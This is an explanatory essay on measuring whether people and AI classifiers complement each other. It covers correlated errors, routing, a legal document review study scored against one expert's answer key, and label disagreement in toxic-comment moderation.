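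The same test can compare a reviewer with a classifier directly. In the invented set, the reviewer alone was right in 19 cases and the classifier alone in 16. The p-value is about 0.74, so her lead of three cases is almost no evidence of which is better.

### Shared errors

If people's errors had been independent of the AI's, people would have corrected about 148 of its 296 errors instead of 85. About half of the shortfall comes from some tasks being hard for both people and the AI. The rest comes from people and the AI failing on the same questions within a task.

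Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula that connects such overlap to the correlation between errors, ρ. If people are wrong on a share h of questions and the AI on a share a, then

share both get wrong = h × a + ρ × √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a)).

Here the share is 211/952 = 0.222, which gives a ρ of 0.28. A ρ of 0 would mean that errors were uncorrelated, and a ρ of 1 would mean that the lay raters and the model failed on exactly the same questions.

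Guo and colleagues also claim that above a certain correlation, no rule based on answers and confidence can do better than the more accurate side. This limit calls for caution because they only sketch the proof, which depends on a particular model of how confidence arises. They also contradict themselves, writing that the limit for two equally accurate judges is roughly equal to their accuracy but that nearly perfect judges need almost uncorrelated errors.

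Byun and Wilder reach a more limited conclusion for a person who doesn't know how good the AI is. If her errors and the AI's are positively correlated, she can be sure of gaining from the AI only if it is informative enough, and her own judgement noisy enough, to make up for the correlation. In forecasting data, they found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

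The people who answered Xu and colleagues' questions could use AI tools, which may have made their errors more like GPT-5-mini's. A study could check this by recording which tools people used.

### Larger models and expert reviewers

Xu and colleagues tested only one small model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, compared people with Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini on 3,957 questions from eight data sets. The human majority was right about 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet about 65.3%. The scores were close partly because the researchers had chosen tasks on which models scored below 70%.

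People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so perfect routing would have raised Sonnet's score to 78.0%. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. People therefore offered more potential corrections than a second model did, but the routing rules didn't identify them reliably enough to improve accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups and, for each one, used the result from the routing rule that did best on the test questions. Even with this advantage, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of people alone and the model alone.

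*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models people and AI as each drawing pieces of evidence from a common pool. Suppose the pool has 100 pieces and a person has 20 of them. On average, an AI with a random 40 pieces would lack 12 of hers, and an AI with a random 80 would lack only 4. The model therefore suggests that a person may have less to add as AI improves, unless she has evidence from outside the pool.

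Experts are more likely to have such evidence, but Xu and colleagues tested only lay people. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam contain questions written for specialists, so the results are little guide to what a chemist or physicist could add. The study's presentation of GPQA was also flawed, because the correct answer was always the first option. People chose the first option 38% of the time on GPQA, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice tasks. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the first option, but it could equally be skill, since that option was always correct.

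Experts might be worth consulting more often, but a router would still need a way to choose the cases to send them. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the router must estimate, from the information available to it, whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. Suppose a doctor is right 95% of the time about patients she has treated for years and 60% of the time about others, and half of her patients are in each group. If the router has no information about which patients she knows, it can only use her average of 77.5%. It would then assign every case to an AI that is right 80% of the time, including the cases on which the doctor would do better.

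## Legal reviewers and AI when the answer key is another reviewer

Judging whether a person or an AI is more likely to be right requires knowing the right answers. Later events, such as a biopsy result or a new arrest, sometimes reveal them, but this rarely happens in legal document review. Reviewers search a company's files for "responsive" documents, which the company must give to the other side in a lawsuit. The reference label is usually one experienced lawyer's opinion.

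The American law firm Redgrave tested AI on this task in 2026, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. *Results Are In* describes the study. Keeling, who led it, wrote the article for the blog of Relativity, which makes the AI tool. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules, so mentioning opioid sales was not enough.

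The study compared the AI with a team of 24 reviewers. Active-learning software ordered the team's documents, using each decision to move those most likely to be responsive to the front. Cimplifi, the company that ran the team, says in its statement *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers didn't know they were in a study. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's answers, and marked 73 as responsive.

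*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the data. The counts below follow from the rates it reports.

| | Flagged, of 1,000 | Expert agreed | True positive rate (95% interval) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 224 | 64 | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 28.6% |
| Review team | 120 | 47 | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) | 39.2% |

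(Lawyers call the true positive rate recall and the positive predictive value precision.)

### Ten changed answers

The expert then re-read 151 documents that the AI had flagged and he had rejected, this time with the AI's reasons and citations. He changed ten of them to responsive. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, a critique in the legal technology press, reports that he also moved six to "borderline".

| | Original labels (73 responsive) | With the ten changes (83) | Counting the six borderline too (89) |
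|---|---|---|---|
| AI, true positive rate | 87.7% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| AI, positive predictive value | 28.6% | 33.0% | 35.7% |
| Expert's first labels, true positive rate | 100% | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| Review team, true positive rate | 64.4% | 57% to 69% | 53% to 71% |

(The team's new rate is a range because the published figures don't show how many of the changed documents it had flagged.)

With the ten changes, the AI appears to find slightly more than the expert who wrote the key. But the re-reading covered only documents that the AI had flagged and the expert had not, so any change could only add a success for the AI and a miss for the expert. The expert's first labels still have a positive predictive value of 100% because nobody questioned any document he had accepted.

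Nobody re-read the nine documents that he had accepted and the AI had rejected. If he had withdrawn some of those, the AI's score would have risen again. Mistakes that he and the AI shared would lower its score, and any such mistakes are among the 64 documents both accepted and the 767 both rejected. If only eight of the 767 were really responsive, the AI's true positive rate would be 74/91, or 81%.

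The review team was also at a disadvantage. The expert had rejected 73 of the documents it flagged (by coincidence, the same as the number he accepted), and he reconsidered only those that the AI had flagged too.

Cameron points out that without a second expert, nobody can tell whether the AI's reasons corrected the first expert or merely persuaded him. Ordinary inconsistency could also explain the changes. Cormack and Grossman cite an earlier study in which a state archivist judged the same documents twice. The overlap between his two readings, meaning the number of documents he flagged both times divided by the number he flagged at least once, was between 0.60 and 0.81 depending on the task. If Redgrave's expert were that consistent and again flagged 73 documents, a second unaided reading of all 1,000 would add between 8 and 18 new ones and drop as many, so ten additions are weak evidence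 that the AI's reasons made a difference. The study could have tested this by withholding the AI's reasons for a random half of the documents he re-read.

### What the review team's score measures

Cormack and Grossman argue that the review team's 64% recall mostly reflects how often the team and the expert disagreed about what counts as responsive, rather than how many responsive documents people miss. The software had shown the team nearly all of the 73 documents the expert considered responsive, and the team read them and rejected about a third.

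The AI's 88% didn't have to pass through that filter. Cormack and Grossman therefore compare the two methods under the same rule:

| Who has the final say | AI, true positive rate | Active-learning software, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Review team | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software itself | 88% | 97.2% |

The 97.2% is less impressive given that the software had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, since picking that many at random would find 76% of the responsive ones. Cormack and Grossman accept that courts and lawyers would probably consider this use of the software disproportionate because of the cost of the human review it requires. They also have an interest in the result, since they recommend their own methods in place of both.

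The time it saves is a stronger argument for the AI. Its workflow took 18 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team. However, it would flag about 10,000 of the 45,004 documents. If people then read them all at roughly the team's pace, that would add about 330 hours.

Cameron writes that, by its own quality check, the team had found 100% of the responsive documents. The check sampled documents that the process had set aside, but it didn't count a responsive document as a miss if a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected it, so it in effect measured the team against its own judgement.

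### How a wrong key changes a score

Suppose the key is right with probability k, and the person or classifier being marked is right with probability a. If their errors are independent, the score on yes-or-no questions is

score = a × k + (1 − a) × (1 − k).

The second term is there because two wrong answers agree.

| True accuracy | Score if the key is right 98% of the time | Score if the key is right 70% of the time |
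|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 70% |
| 80% | 79% | 62% |
| 70% | 69% | 58% |

The middle column might describe easy cases, and the last column borderline ones. On borderline cases, a second, equally accurate expert scores 58%, although she is right 70% of the time. A true ten-point lead in accuracy also shrinks to four points. Confirming the lead, with both sides scored on the same cases, takes about six times as many cases as it would with a perfect answer key.

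An analyst can estimate k by having two equally good experts label the same cases. They agree with probability k² + (1 − k)², so agreement of 58% implies that each is right 70% of the time. This again assumes independent errors. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often, and the estimate of k is too high.

A reviewer who shares the answer key's mistakes can score higher than a more accurate classifier. Suppose a key for 1,000 documents has 100 wrong labels. A classifier is wrong about 50 documents, and its errors are independent of the key's. A reviewer trained by the expert who wrote the key is wrong about 150, including 80 of the 100 that the expert got wrong.

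| | Truly right | Agrees with the 900 correct labels | Agrees with the 100 wrong labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 95% | 855 | 5 | 86% |
| Reviewer | 85% | 830 | 80 | 91% |

The classifier is right more often than the key, but it scores 86%. The reviewer is right less often than either and scores 91%.

Percentage agreement can also hide how much experts differ when positives are rare. Redgrave's team and expert gave the same answer for about 90% of the 1,000 documents, mostly because both rejected the easy negatives. Of the 146 documents that at least one of them marked positive, both marked only 47, an overlap of 0.32. Overlap this low is normal for the field. In two earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.35 between professional reviewers.

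### Re-reading the disagreements

An organisation can ask a third person to settle every disagreement between the classifier and the answer key. That person should see both the documents accepted only in the key and those accepted only by the classifier, without knowing which answer came from which source. If they see the reasons for one answer, they should also see the reasons for the other.

In the example above, suppose the person settling disagreements makes no mistakes. Settling the classifier's 140 disagreements with the key raises its score from 86% to 95.5%, close to its true score. Settling only the reviewer's 90 disagreements raises her score from 91% to 93%, further from her true 85%, because the 80 mistakes she shares with the key are never checked. The remedy is to correct one key using both sets of disagreements, then score both the classifier and the reviewer against it. The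 classifier's disagreements expose 95 of the key's 100 errors, so the reviewer's score falls to about 85%.

This works only because the classifier and the reviewer make different mistakes. To look for errors everyone shares, the organisation can add a random sample of undisputed cases to the pile. For Redgrave, that would have meant the 169 documents on which the AI and the expert disagreed, those on which only the team disagreed with the expert, and perhaps 100 of the rest. Even 100 might not be enough. If 1% of the undisputed documents were wrongly labelled, a sample of 100 would miss all of them more than a third of the time.

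The third person makes mistakes too, and on borderline documents her label may be just another opinion. A later outcome avoids this problem, but few documents have one. A document's importance may become clear at trial, but only if someone produced it, so outcomes are missing for the same reason as in the bail cases. In content moderation, a successful appeal is another person's judgement, not an outcome.

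### Toxic comments and majority votes

Another approach is to collect several labels for each case and keep them all. Tests of toxic-comment classifiers usually combine several people's labels into one by majority vote, and on a popular data set from Google's Jigsaw unit, classifiers reached an AUC of 0.95. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead compared each prediction with the individual people's opinions. By that measure, even an ideal classifier that always matched the majority would have an AUC of only 0.73.

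The hundred invented cases show why. Suppose the scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 are now the shares of people who find each comment toxic. A classifier that flags exactly the comments most people find toxic is 100% accurate against the majority labels. But it agrees with a randomly chosen person only 66% of the time, which is the highest rate any yes-or-no rule can achieve on these cases.

Part of the disagreement is noise, since people click the wrong button or change their minds. Gordon and colleagues therefore tried to estimate each person's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. Some data sets contain repeated questions, which show how often answers flip. If a person departs from her primary label 10% of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time. At that rate, if 20% of people label a comment toxic, about 12.5% really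 consider it toxic. Where no questions were repeated, the researchers estimated the flip rate from patterns in the labels, which is less certain.

Removing the noise barely changed the conclusion for toxic comments, because most of the disagreement that mattered was stable. The whole adjustment was small for ordinary tasks such as recognising objects in pictures.

The 0.73 describes a classifier that answers only yes or no. As with the mammogram ratings, a ranking of the same comments by the share of people who object could have a higher AUC. This doesn't affect Gordon and colleagues' main argument, that a website must either remove a comment or leave it up. A classifier that predicts a 60–40 split perfectly will still lead to a decision that 40% of people reject.

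### Reporting results by agreement

With several labels per case, an analyst can report results separately for cases where people agree and cases where they don't. This helps distinguish clear classifier errors from verdicts that people themselves dispute. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) describes a friendly compliment containing a swear word, which Google's Perspective classifier scored at 0.83 for toxicity. Every rater found it harmless, so the classifier was plainly wrong. Among all the comments in the classifier's highest band, the raters' typical verdict differed from the classifier's 49% of the time. But the researchers deliberately chose comments that people disputed, and they warn against estimating overall accuracy from such a sample.

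How analysts group cases can also change the base rate. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) scores disagreement on each comment from 0 to 1. To measure it well, the researchers kept only comments with at least ten raters, which raised the share of toxic comments from 8% to 39%. Analysts therefore can't directly compare results across groups with different levels of agreement unless they account for the base rate. Raters who agree can also all be making the same mistake.

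Disputed cases are common even among experienced moderators. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, containing 4.3 million entries. Moderators disputed one case in seven, often where a user's intent was hard to read, as in trolling. Almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision. This doesn't show that automation causes disputes, because the share of undisputed cases that were automated could be just as high. The logs may also understate disagreement if most decisions are never reviewed again.

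A system that could predict which cases people will dispute could send those to several reviewers instead of one. *Venire* (2024) tests this on comments with five ratings each. Its predictions were better when the input included which five people had rated the comment, so disagreement depended on the raters as well as on the text. A majority vote also discards some toxic labels. Raters gave a "toxic" label 29% of the time, but only 21% of comments had a toxic majority.

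### When there is no single correct label

Some researchers think part of this disagreement will never go away, because it reflects people's values. Gordon and colleagues doubt there will ever be a global consensus on what counts as harassment, and cite a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech barely improved their agreement. On this view, labeling a disputed post by majority vote means choosing whose opinion counts rather than finding the truth.

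*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposes making that decision openly. Moderators choose the make-up of a "jury", and the system bases its decision on those jurors' views instead of a simple majority of everyone who labelled the data. In a test, the chosen juries were more diverse than the original pool of raters and led to different decisions on 14% of comments, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Neither set of decisions is more accurate in any neutral sense. A site that compares a moderator with a classifier therefore has to say whose labels it used, or a moderator who shares a minority's view will look unreliable.

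If disputed posts have no correct answer, accuracy can't be the reason for sending them to a person. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends aiming for legitimacy in such cases, with the AI supplying reasons and a human expert deciding. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation needs deliberation, appeals and an understanding of the community's values. But a moderator who reads the AI's argument first may, like the DeepMind fact-checkers, repeat its opinion as her own.

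Not every disagreement is about values. The archivist who judged the same documents twice may have given different answers without changing his principles. Asking reviewers some of the same questions a few weeks later, without reminding them of their answers, helps to distinguish different standards from inconsistency. If two reviewers each repeat their own answers and still differ, they probably apply different standards, and someone with authority has to choose between them. In a lawsuit, that is the lawyer who signs off the production and, if the other side objects, the judge. If the reviewers contradict their own earlier answers, better instructions or more readings per case may help.
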